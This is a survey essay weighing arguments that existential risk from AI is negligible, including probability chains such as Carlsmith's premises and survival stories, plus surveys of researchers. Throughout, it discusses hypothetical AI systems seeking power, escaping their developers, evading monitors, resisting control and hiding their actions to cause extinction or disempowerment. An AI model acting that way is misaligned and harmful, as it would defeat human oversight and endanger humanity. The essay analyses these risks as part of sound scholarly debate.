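Only a real conflict could test premise 4 conclusively, so the evidence has to come indirectly from exercises in which AI systems try to get past human monitors, studies of how much damage societies can survive, and records of how much control people have already handed over to AI. Those records would also help in assessing gradual disempowerment, especially if they showed how often people take back decisions they have delegated to AI and what they lose by doing so.

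## Arguments that the risk is negligible

Many experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero, for several reasons. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) counted the reasons given on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests have included many leading AI researchers and executives. The researchers used language models to extract guests' statements about AI from 493 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026, and to break each argument into its premises. Two people checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

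The podcast yielded 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 of them optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The most common reason for optimism, given by ten speakers, was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Others argued that AI lacks dangerous drives because it is designed rather than evolved, a form of the objection that AI has no wants. These are small counts from a single podcast, and the earliest guests were talking about much weaker AI. The most common reason is also about timing, so someone could hold it and still expect superintelligence to be very dangerous when it came.

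Koçak and colleagues compared the optimists' arguments with the pessimists' and found that about two-thirds of the underlying disagreements were about forecasts or causes, 19% were about current facts, and 11% were about values. People who dismiss the risk seem mostly to agree with people who fear it about what AI can do today and how bad extinction would be. They disagree about what AI will become and whether anyone could control it.

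An argument for dismissing the risk might show that the risk is zero, that it is small, or only that it will arrive later. People often treat an argument for one of these conclusions as support for another.

### AGI is impossible or far off

The risk from AGI would be zero if AGI could never exist. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, comes close to arguing that it can't in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a *Journal of Cyber Policy* article whose subtitle calls AGI an illusion. An earlier version of his case, the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper?* (2024), attributes the fear of AGI partly to anthropomorphism, the habit of crediting machines with human goals and a wish to survive. It also rejects the assumption that superior calculation would give an AGI unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions. Mueller's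 main concern is policy, where he thinks the myth of an all-powerful AGI draws attention away from specific AI applications and encourages overregulation.

Mueller is right that calculation does not bring unlimited control, but to cause a catastrophe an AI would need only enough control to defeat the people trying to stop it. Showing that "general intelligence" is a confused idea also does little to show that the risk is negligible, because an AI could have the dangerous abilities without being general.

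Deciding whether language models count as AGI would not make them any more or less dangerous. In early 2026 a commentary in *Nature* declared that they already qualify. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, disagrees and traces the claim to functionalism, roughly the theory that anything that functions in the right way has a mind. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that general intelligence requires sentience, which language models lack. If she is right, a machine without sentience could never be an AGI, but it might still be able to take over.

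LeCun thinks that human-level AI is possible but that the currently dominant approach will not produce it. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) quotes a paper in which he and Jacob Browning, a computer scientist, wrote that a system trained on language alone would "never approximate human intelligence", however long it trained. In their view, AI has to learn by interacting with the world, because text only describes it. LeCun said in 2024 that general intelligence would not arrive as a single event and would take "years, maybe decades".

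LeCun also argues for safety on grounds that do not depend on AGI being far off. In Koçak and colleagues' reconstruction of one of his podcast interviews, he argues that AI will improve gradually and that each breakthrough will spread quickly through the industry, so nobody will gain a lasting and decisive lead. He adds that people have found countermeasures to new technologies throughout history. If AI systems try to manipulate people, he says, each person will have an AI assistant at least as clever as the attacker, which will block the messages as a spam filter does. He concludes that the risks are overstated and manageable.

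Koçak and colleagues set this against the reasoning of Roman Yampolskiy, who holds that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. They trace the disagreement to three questions:

- Will AI improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up?
- Could a large number of good AI systems make a catastrophic failure recoverable?
- Does the history of countermeasures apply to a risk that allows no second chance?

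The third question seems the most awkward for LeCun. Spam filters are useful even though they are imperfect, because missed spam does little harm and engineers can study it to improve the filters. Developers can't improve AI this way if the first serious failure is irreversible. LeCun's defence also assumes that developers can build trustworthy assistants, which contradicts premise 2 of the argument for existential risk. If most assistants came from a few companies using similar methods, they might share the same flaw, and having many of them would add little protection. However, if AI does improve gradually, most failures will be small and people can learn from them. This part of LeCun's case supports the view that the risk is small, provided that the early failures resemble the later ones.

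Some of the evidence that AGI is far off now looks weak. In July 2025 Brookings reported that simply training larger models on more data had "hit a wall". It cited Apple research in which "reasoning" models failed on harder versions of puzzles. It also said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician.

The claims that AI cannot reason through long, difficult problems or contribute to AI research are no longer plausible. Klainerman, himself a sceptic, describes several of the events that undermined them. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. As many as 10,000 AI agents had worked on it together. In October the company released hundreds of AI-written manuscripts across many fields of mathematics. An AI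 system called AlphaEvolve has also proposed and tested changes to algorithms, including some used to train its own underlying language model.

Showing that one method will fail is weak evidence of when AGI will arrive if developers are free to change methods. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. They may have been right, but AI companies have done more than scale up the approaches of early 2025. Their models now learn from images as well as language and, by trial and error, from the results of their own actions.

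Brookings noted that the latest gains at the time were largely confined to science, mathematics, logic and coding, where a computer can often check the answer and reward the model for getting it right. This observation has held up better, as the most impressive results since then have come from the same fields. Judgement in unfamiliar situations and skilled physical work are harder to reward this way.

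Klainerman accepts that machines will increasingly outperform people at tasks traditionally taken to measure intelligence. He doubts that they can develop new concepts, because training improves a system's score on an objective that people have chosen, and he asks what objective could have led a machine to discover calculus or evolution. He compares machines improving themselves without people to creating life in a laboratory. Biologists have made substantial progress on separate components over seventy years, but they still cannot make the parts sustain one another as they do in a living cell.

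Neither point is decisive. Evolution did not select for the ability to do calculus, but it produced minds that invented it. And AI could speed up AI research a great deal even if it still needed human help. A laboratory in which people chose the goals and machines did most of the work might progress very fast. Klainerman's analogy is a reason to doubt a runaway intelligence explosion, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI will surpass people by ordinary means.

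The claim that AGI is far off therefore supports only the conclusion that the risk will come later, not that it is negligible. Brookings describes alignment as a major unsolved problem and calls the development of generally intelligent systems "extremely risky" until researchers make progress on it, but is reassured by the time that remains. A reader who accepts this reasoning but expects AGI sooner should conclude that the problem is urgent.

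### AI will spread slowly and stay under control

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely less on what AI cannot do in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society, but only as electricity and the internet did, and they count both as "normal" technologies. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future, and to prescribe how people should treat it. Only the prediction bears directly on how large the risk will be.

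Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's main economic effects to take decades, because they expect limits on speed at every stage from inventing a technology to adapting to it. Narayanan's slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology* divides this process into new methods, the products that developers build with them, early adoption, and the slower adaptation of people and institutions. A language model is a method, for example, and an AI code editor is a product. A model can do very well on tests without being useful in a product, and an organisation may need years to reorganise its work around a useful product. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work, which took decades.

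Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence an incoherent idea and expect control to remain with people. If they are right, AI systems will gain power only as fast as people and organisations choose to give it to them. Organisations will usually try a system on less important work first, and will notice many of its faults there. People can also use ordinary controls, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access, without first working out how to give it exactly the right goals.

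Kapoor and Narayanan have since defended this position without changing its substance. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, answers common misunderstandings and compares their view with AI 2027, a forecast in which AI agents speed up AI research and soon become far more capable than people. They are expanding the essay into a book planned for 2027. In June 2026 they still described the subject of their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence".

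*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) groups other people who have reached similar conclusions, for different reasons, under a "replacement doctrine". Its supporters expect AI to take over many human tasks without causing extinction or giving one country overwhelming military power. Some expect partial automation, while others think people may eventually take part in the economy only as consumers and owners of capital. Several still fear mass unemployment, extreme concentration of wealth, or large-scale deception.

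The most detailed reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that adoption will be slow, that the speed of AI progress is strictly limited, and that control is sufficient without alignment. Slow adoption matters less to existential risk than it may appear to, because an AI company can use a new system in its own research long before any hospital or bank has approved it. The system could therefore speed up AI research, or try to escape from its developers, before anyone else had adopted it. Caution among customers would not prevent that, and as Scribner notes, the leading AI companies are under pressure from their shareholders.

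Slow change is not always safe. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a gradual change can still be a break with the past. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, would be such a break. Narayanan and Kapoor answer the fear of a sudden takeover well by explaining why people would have time to notice and respond. Their argument works less well against gradual disempowerment, because AI would weaken the institutions they rely on to govern it.

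This argument supports the view that the risk is small as long as ordinary controls keep working, and that AI's wider effects will come later. It cannot show that the risk is zero, because it covers only the foreseeable future and would fail if AI laboratories proved to be an exception to the usual pattern of slow adoption.

### Killing everyone is physically hard

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, asked in a 2025 study whether an AI that wanted to kill everyone could do it. They did not ask whether an AI would try, and they distrusted forecasts of the probability of extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively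 an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. Their reason for the hypothesis was that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

The team examined nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and counted only the death of every human being as extinction. They thought that even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 existing warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. There would be less soot than there was ash from the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

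The team found pandemics harder to dismiss and judged an engineered one to be a plausible extinction threat, although it would have to be extraordinarily lethal. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer estimates that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000 survivors, a disease would have to kill all but one person in two million. Communities would also isolate themselves once they understood what was happening. The team reached a similar verdict on climate change, since ordinary warming would leave some places habitable but deliberately producing much more powerful greenhouse gases might not.

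Vermeer adds that none of these extinctions could happen by accident, and that each would be immensely difficult to bring about. The AI would have to meet four conditions:

1. It has the objective of causing extinction.
2. It gains control of the physical systems that create the threat.
3. It persuades people to help, and hides what it is doing for long enough to succeed.
4. It can keep operating without people, because it would have to finish the task after society had begun to collapse.

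An AI's attempt would fail unless it met all four. But Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create such an AI, perhaps unintentionally. The study therefore does not support its starting hypothesis. In Scientific American, he concludes that it is "not absurd" to think AI could one day kill everyone. He still opposes halting AI development, because he thinks people should not give up its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe.

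*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in the magazine *Noema*, focuses on the fourth condition. AI depends on people for power stations, chips, cables and data centres. The essay argues that a superintelligence would recognise this and try to preserve humanity, unless machines had taken over the whole chain of production from mining onwards. Robotics advances more slowly than software, so automating that chain would take a long time, and people could intervene at each major step, which the essay calls a "checkpoint". It adds that intelligence does not determine which species survive. The spread of plants in the late Devonian period helped to cause the loss of three-quarters of all species, many of which were probably more intelligent than plants.

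The dependence on people is a good reason not to expect an AI to kill everyone soon, but it gives little reason to expect an AI to leave people in charge, because a system that needed workers could try to control them. The plants also show how one species can destroy many others by changing their environment, without intending to or winning any contest. That supports the worry that AI might kill people as a side effect of pursuing something else.

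The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, makes a related objection to the RAND study in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in a country they want to control. In 1940 the Netherlands, with some nine million inhabitants, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, so the difficulty of killing everyone at once would not protect humanity.

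This objection identifies the main limit of the RAND study, although the Dutch example is less helpful than it looks. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and most of them expected to live. People who believed that surrender meant extinction would have much more reason to keep fighting. The occupation also ended after five years, so it would not count under the definitions used for existential risk. The example shows that taking control can require far less killing than extinction does, but not that an AI could take or keep control.

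The Observatory also complains that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would restrict itself to three methods. One reader replied that critics should first name another method. That seems a fair request, but failing to name one is only weak evidence that none exists, since nobody in 1900 would have named nuclear weapons.

The physical argument supports the view that the risk of rapid extinction is small, though Vermeer does not claim it is zero. It gives little reason to dismiss the risk of permanent disempowerment, which would not require an AI to find and kill the last isolated communities.

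### The claim distracts from present harms

The last common objection is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. Richards and colleagues list surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions, the effects on workers and the misuse of AI by authoritarian governments. They argue that lawmaking, research funds and attention are limited, so making extinction a global priority must take something away from these problems. Safety rules could also conflict with one another. For example, restricting the open release of AI models might help prevent a rogue AI but could also reduce transparency and protect monopolies.

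Some skeptics compare the case for acting on existential risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because disbelief risks an infinite loss. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, then any chance of it above zero outweighs every ordinary problem. People do not set priorities that way. Societies know that a large asteroid could cause extinction, but they spend relatively little on preventing it because the chance is low and other problems are more pressing.

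*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this argument in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, others read headlines about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and some also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

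The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. In the second, readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. In all groups, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

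These results are good evidence against a simple form of the distraction argument, in which ordinary readers can worry about only one kind of risk. They are much weaker evidence about the institutions that Richards and colleagues had in mind, because an experiment with headlines cannot show how a parliament would divide its limited days for debate, or a research funder its fixed budget, over several years. Hoes and Gilardi also collected their data in 2024, long before Coxon's resignation brought the subject to a much larger audience.

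The argument that existential risk distracts from other problems is about priorities. Even if concern about the risk did draw money and attention from those problems, that would not show that the risk is zero, small or distant. Richards and colleagues do call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, but they base that on AI's dependence on people and on the checkpoints. They also describe it as "not an impossibility" and want some research on it to continue.

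Whether the distraction argument succeeds depends on the size of the risk. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He offers a crude comparison with commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per ten million flights, and suggests that an acceptable risk to the whole species should be no higher than that. People who want to set the risk aside therefore carry a heavier burden of proof than people who want to investigate it, and they should consider how likely they are to be wrong. Price also sees no need to choose between present and future harms, because good regulation of AI has to deal with both.

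Price's principle does not show that the risk is high, and taken alone it might seem to forbid almost anything someone could imagine ending in disaster. He replies that this problem arises with tiny probabilities, and that experts' estimates for AI are far from tiny. He and Richards and colleagues therefore disagree more about how large the risk is than about how to set priorities. Someone who puts the risk at one in a billion could accept Price's standard and still want to spend the money on other problems, but someone who puts it at one in a hundred could not.

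## Putting numbers on the premises

If one person puts the risk at one in a billion and another at one in a hundred, we can't tell from the totals alone where they disagree. Some researchers therefore divide the catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities of those steps, as in the chain that Cheung drew from Gowers's reasoning. Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The multiplication rule is a theorem of probability, so the disputes are about which steps to include and what numbers to give them.

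### Six premises and a total

The best-known calculation of this kind is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which estimates the probability that misaligned AI systems will seek power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. It assigns a probability to each premise, assuming that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
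| 1. People can afford to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand power | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
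| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the total the most. Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that would behave well in every possible situation. But he thought practical safety might not be that hard, because a deployed system meets only some situations and its owners can limit what it can do. He also expected tests to expose many faults before deployment. On premise 5, he saw a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the loss of all human power.

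He did not claim much precision. When he tried low and high estimates for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note putting his estimate above 10%, but he gave no reasons and did not revise the six figures. His essay from May 2023 may explain part of the change. In it, he writes that he now gives less weight to his gut, which was comparatively sceptical about doom. He also discusses the rule that a person's estimate today should equal the average of what they expect it to be later. Someone who expects to be more frightened, on average, after meeting the next generation of AI should therefore be more frightened already.

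Carlsmith gave a clearer reason for pessimism in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), which he wrote as he left a large funder of AI safety research to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. By then he put the probability that the technology would destroy humanity's entire future in double digits, and this estimate was not limited to the period up to 2070. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could find for aligning superintelligence, and doing so made him more pessimistic. He summarises the plan as either getting lucky or having AI systems short of superintelligence solve the problem.

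Modest increases in the first five figures, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, would raise the total from 5% to 10%. Treating the first two premises as certain and leaving the other four unchanged gives 9.9%. Treating those two as certain is easier to defend now than in 2021, since companies already use AI agents and are competing to build better ones.

Any product of six factors is this sensitive to its inputs. Someone who gives each of six premises a 90% chance gets 53% for all six together, while someone who gives each a 50% chance gets about 1.6%. Their results differ by a factor of 34, although their estimates for each premise differ by less than a factor of two.

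The breakdown does help locate a disagreement. The forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-run forecasts of world events. Carlsmith reports their median answers from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Their answers were higher than his on the first three premises (80%, 90% and 58%) and much lower on the last three (25%, 5% and 40%). They thought it fairly likely that people would build systems with dangerous flaws, but expected people to stop them before the systems took over.

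### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the question from the other side. They ask what would save humanity, and describe four "survival stories":

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful.
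- **Alignment:** very powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** some powerful AI systems have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity survives if any one of these stories comes true, so destruction requires all four to fail. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years and count near-extinction and loss of autonomy as destruction, so their totals are not directly comparable to an estimate for 2070.

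They work out the total for several imaginary people. Each figure in the table is the probability that a story comes true if the stories to its left have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
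| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply that factor to the probability of survival, which is only about three times as high for the strong optimist as for the pessimist.

They consider the strong optimist's confidence unjustified, because every story faces a serious difficulty. Countries and companies are racing each other, which makes it hard to agree on a ban. AI systems might compete with people for scarce resources and resist attempts to control them. Oversight would have to become more and more reliable as AI became more powerful. They conclude that the probability of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%". Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance still leaves a 20% chance of very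 powerful AI. To keep the probability of destruction at or below 5%, that person must believe that alignment or oversight would then work at least 75% of the time.

It is fair to ask this of optimists, who often criticise stories of doom without saying what they expect to happen instead. But the result depends on how many stories are listed. A fifth story with a 50% chance would halve every total in the table. Cappelen and colleagues accept that other stories may exist, but see no reason to think adding them would vindicate the strong optimist.

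In a reply, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that a plateau might not save humanity. She draws on Atoosa Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk, in which many lesser harms weaken society until some shock brings it down. A financial crisis can start among many connected banks that have gradually become fragile, even if no single bank is powerful enough to wreck the world economy. Moderately capable AI, used throughout the economy, governments and armies, could make society fragile in a similar way even if AI never improved much further.

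If she is right, humanity might not survive even if one layer succeeds, and the multiplication leaves out that possibility. Cappelen and colleagues could define a technical plateau more strictly, as one where AI never becomes able to contribute to a slow collapse. But AI would then have to stop improving much sooner, and may already have passed that point, so a technical plateau would be much less likely.

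Vredenburgh also doubts that a ban would come in time. Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident is one of the most likely causes of a ban, and suggest that work to prevent accidents could have the hidden drawback of making a ban less likely. But accumulative risk may build up without an accident to warn people. Banks ran down their reserves for years without an alarming failure, because a bank that was short of cash could borrow from another. A rule against taking serious risks might not help either. Each decision to build a slightly more advanced AI adds very little risk, so the rule would permit it, even if the whole series was far too dangerous. And a regulator who deliberately left an accident possible would be using its victims as a mere means to help others.

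### Correlated steps and missing routes

Multiplying goes wrong when people estimate each step on its own instead of assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose that AI is either easy or hard to control, with equal probability. If it is easy, each of four safeguards fails 10% of the time. If it is hard, each fails 90% of the time. In both cases the safeguards fail independently of one another. Taken separately, each safeguard fails half the time, and four factors of one half give 6.25%. But the true probability that all four fail is

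½ × 0.1⁴ + ½ × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.33

This is more than five times as high. If the first safeguard fails, AI is probably hard to control, so the probability that the second will fail rises from 50% to 82%.

Carlsmith and Cappelen et al. both use conditional probabilities, so their formulas are correct, but people who fill in the numbers may still get a total that is too low. As Carlsmith notes, they may struggle to fully imagine a world in which all the earlier premises have come true. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the total. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the "multiple stage fallacy".

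The superforecasters' answers could be an example of this bias. Their overall estimate was 1%, but their medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%. The gap is weak evidence, however, because the product of a group's medians need not equal the median of its members' individual totals.

Using fewer premises only partly solves the problem, because it can hide how many things have to happen. Carlsmith also worked through a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he had tried to keep his figures consistent between versions, so the agreement is not an independent check.

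Failures can also make later failures less likely. If a misaligned system did severe damage without taking over, frightened governments might impose the ban they had rejected. Multiplying separate estimates would then overstate the total risk.

Leaving out a route to catastrophe always makes the total too low. Carlsmith describes his 5% as a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. His total also leaves out people who use AI to seize power. For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki object to representing every pathway with one product of probabilities.

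Overlooking a route to humanity's destruction has the largest proportional effect on very low estimates. Suppose an overlooked route has a 2% chance of destroying humanity if the four survival stories would otherwise have saved it. Including it raises the moderate optimist's total from 6.25% to about 8.1%, and the strong optimist's from 0.01% to about 2%, roughly 200 times as high.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes the broader criticism that Carlsmith asks how a catastrophe might happen instead of how humanity might reach a state in which catastrophe was extremely unlikely. The review compares this to an objection from Nate Soares, who thinks it may be more natural to see many separate ways for things to go wrong than one long chain of events leading to catastrophe. If survival requires six things to go right and each is 90% likely, humanity has a 53% chance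 of surviving, so even someone optimistic about every step would have to accept a 47% risk. Whether Soares's or Carlsmith's version is closer to the truth depends on how many mistakes humanity can survive.

There are also reasons to think some estimates are too high. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere objects to figures such as 80% by 2070. He distrusts long chains of reasoning built from imperfect concepts, and worries that selection effects influence which arguments people discover and pass on. He still considers the risk important. Carlsmith has similar doubts about his own work, because most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it and his scenario feels to him like "a very specific way things could go".

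Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that a formal analysis of uncertainty shows that low-risk worlds are more likely than people have assumed. Similarly, in the example of the four safeguards, the average risk is 33%, but there is an even chance that the actual risk is only 0.01%. Finding out which case is true would therefore be very valuable, but until somebody does, 33% is still the right figure to act on.

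### Which premise could be zero

A product is zero only if one of its factors is exactly zero. Good safeguards can make it very small, but that is also hard. To reach one in ten million, the standard Huw Price borrows from aviation, four equally good safeguards would each have to fail less than 1.8% of the time, even when all the others had failed.

Probably no one could show that any of Carlsmith's premises has a probability of zero. Ruling out premise 1 would require a proof that nobody can ever build the AI systems he describes, and a proof that covered only the years to 2070 would not rule out the risk after that. If such systems are possible, the probability of premise 2 cannot be zero, because people already want AI that can plan and act for them. Ruling out premise 3, 4 or 5 would require a guarantee covering every system that anyone might deploy, including those built by careless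 or hostile people.

Unlike the other premises, premise 6 is largely an ethical claim, which is one reason Carlsmith gives for not deferring to the superforecasters' 40%. Someone certain that AI systems would make excellent use of the future could accept that humanity would lose power and still give premise 6 a probability of zero, because they wouldn't consider that loss a catastrophe.

Ordinary doubt about a premise is not enough to reduce the risk to zero. Häggström accepts that moral truths might exist and might move a superintelligence to act well, but he treats this only as a reason to lower the probability of catastrophe. He is also wary of calling the risk "nonzero", because the word tends to suggest a very small risk, and his own estimate for the next hundred years is roughly 10%.

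Even proving one premise false would remove only the routes that depend on it. Sienicki and Sienicki let an analyst drop a route only by explicitly assuming its probability is zero, which makes the assumption visible to readers but does not make it true. Permanently preventing anyone from building powerful AI would remove far more routes than a proof about alignment, though Vredenburgh's slow collapse might remain if people kept using the AI that already existed.

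### Whether the numbers mean anything

This arithmetic may be pointless if the inputs have no basis. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Nothing supports a p(doom) the way physics and a long record of observations support a weather forecast, or the way a century of flights supports the odds of dying in a plane crash. Shendruk adds that combining experts' guesses only turns many baseless numbers into one.

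Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar case in 2024. In a passage Shendruk quotes, they write that forecasters of this risk have no special knowledge, evidence or models that make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. A probability can be trustworthy if it is based on a reference class of similar past events or a well-tested theory, or if the forecaster has scored well on similar questions. Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe seem to have none of this support.

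A theory of the danger would be hard to test. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that most ways of gathering evidence about the danger involve building powerful AI, which would increase the danger if it is real. It therefore looks for theoretical models instead, and lists five conditions a model must meet to be informative about the arguments for extinction.

The estimates are also hard to score. The probability that people will still be in charge in 2070 is 95% on Carlsmith's original estimate and 99% on the superforecasters', so that outcome would hardly show which estimate was better. The separate premises are more useful for scoring, because people can check whether anyone has built the systems in premise 1, or whether misaligned AI has caused a trillion dollars of damage. But a good score on those would reveal little about a forecaster's judgement on premise 5, since nobody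 has a record of forecasting the permanent defeat of humanity.

*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* shows how much an estimate can depend on method. Its author estimates the probabilities of eleven claims, which together give 42.22%, and then adjusts for other considerations to reach 17.42%, though the two decimal places are not meaningful. Both figures are higher than they were a year earlier, but most of the rise in the final figure came from abandoning an earlier adjustment method, which had cut the estimate more than tenfold.

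The usual reply is that people cannot avoid relying on such odds. Carlsmith observes that people's actions "often express 'bets'" about the future even when they make no explicit forecast. For example, a government that rejects a safety measure as too expensive, knowing it would halve the risk, is acting as if the risk were below some level. Carlsmith also prefers rough numbers to phrases such as "significant risk", because numbers make it easier for people to find out where they disagree.

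This reply seems right, but it shows only that people need some estimate, not that any particular estimate is reliable. The objection also applies to reassuring numbers. If there is no basis for saying 10%, there is none for saying 0.01%, and anyone who calls the risk negligible is also making a claim about probability. Very low figures also raise Bostrom's worry that the analysis behind them may have hidden flaws. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) examines this problem in detail.

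These numbers are safest to use for decisions that would be the same across the whole plausible range. Even the bottom of Carlsmith's range, 1%, is 100,000 times Price's standard, so anyone who accepts both the range and the standard should want a serious effort to reduce the risk. It is harder to decide whether to give up most of the benefits of advanced AI, because a person could reasonably answer differently at 1% and at 40%.

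## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys show which estimates of p(doom) are common among the people who build AI, even if any single estimate is a hunch. Researchers have been running them for more than a decade. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed opinion to see how it was distributed, because some people feared superintelligence while others treated it as science fiction. Their median respondent gave a 50% chance that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist by 2040 to 2050. Later surveys have reached far more people and asked directly about extinction.

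*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. AI Impacts, where Grace leads research, ran another round in 2024, and Grace's *FAQ* (2025) described the results as "coming soon". A year later, other researchers were still comparing their findings with the 2023 answers.

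About half of the respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of these 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

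The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. If nine people say 5% and one says 90%, the median is 5% but the mean is 13.5%. News reports usually give the median, which describes a typical researcher. But someone with no other evidence who thought every respondent equally likely to be right should adopt the mean.

Many respondents, whether optimistic or pessimistic, saw some chance of the opposite extreme. Grace and colleagues found that 68% thought good outcomes from AI that outperforms people at every task were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

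### What the wording changes

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents different versions of the extinction question to test the effect of wording. One version set no time limit, another covered the next hundred years, and a third was about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Every respondent also estimated the chance of "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)". Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

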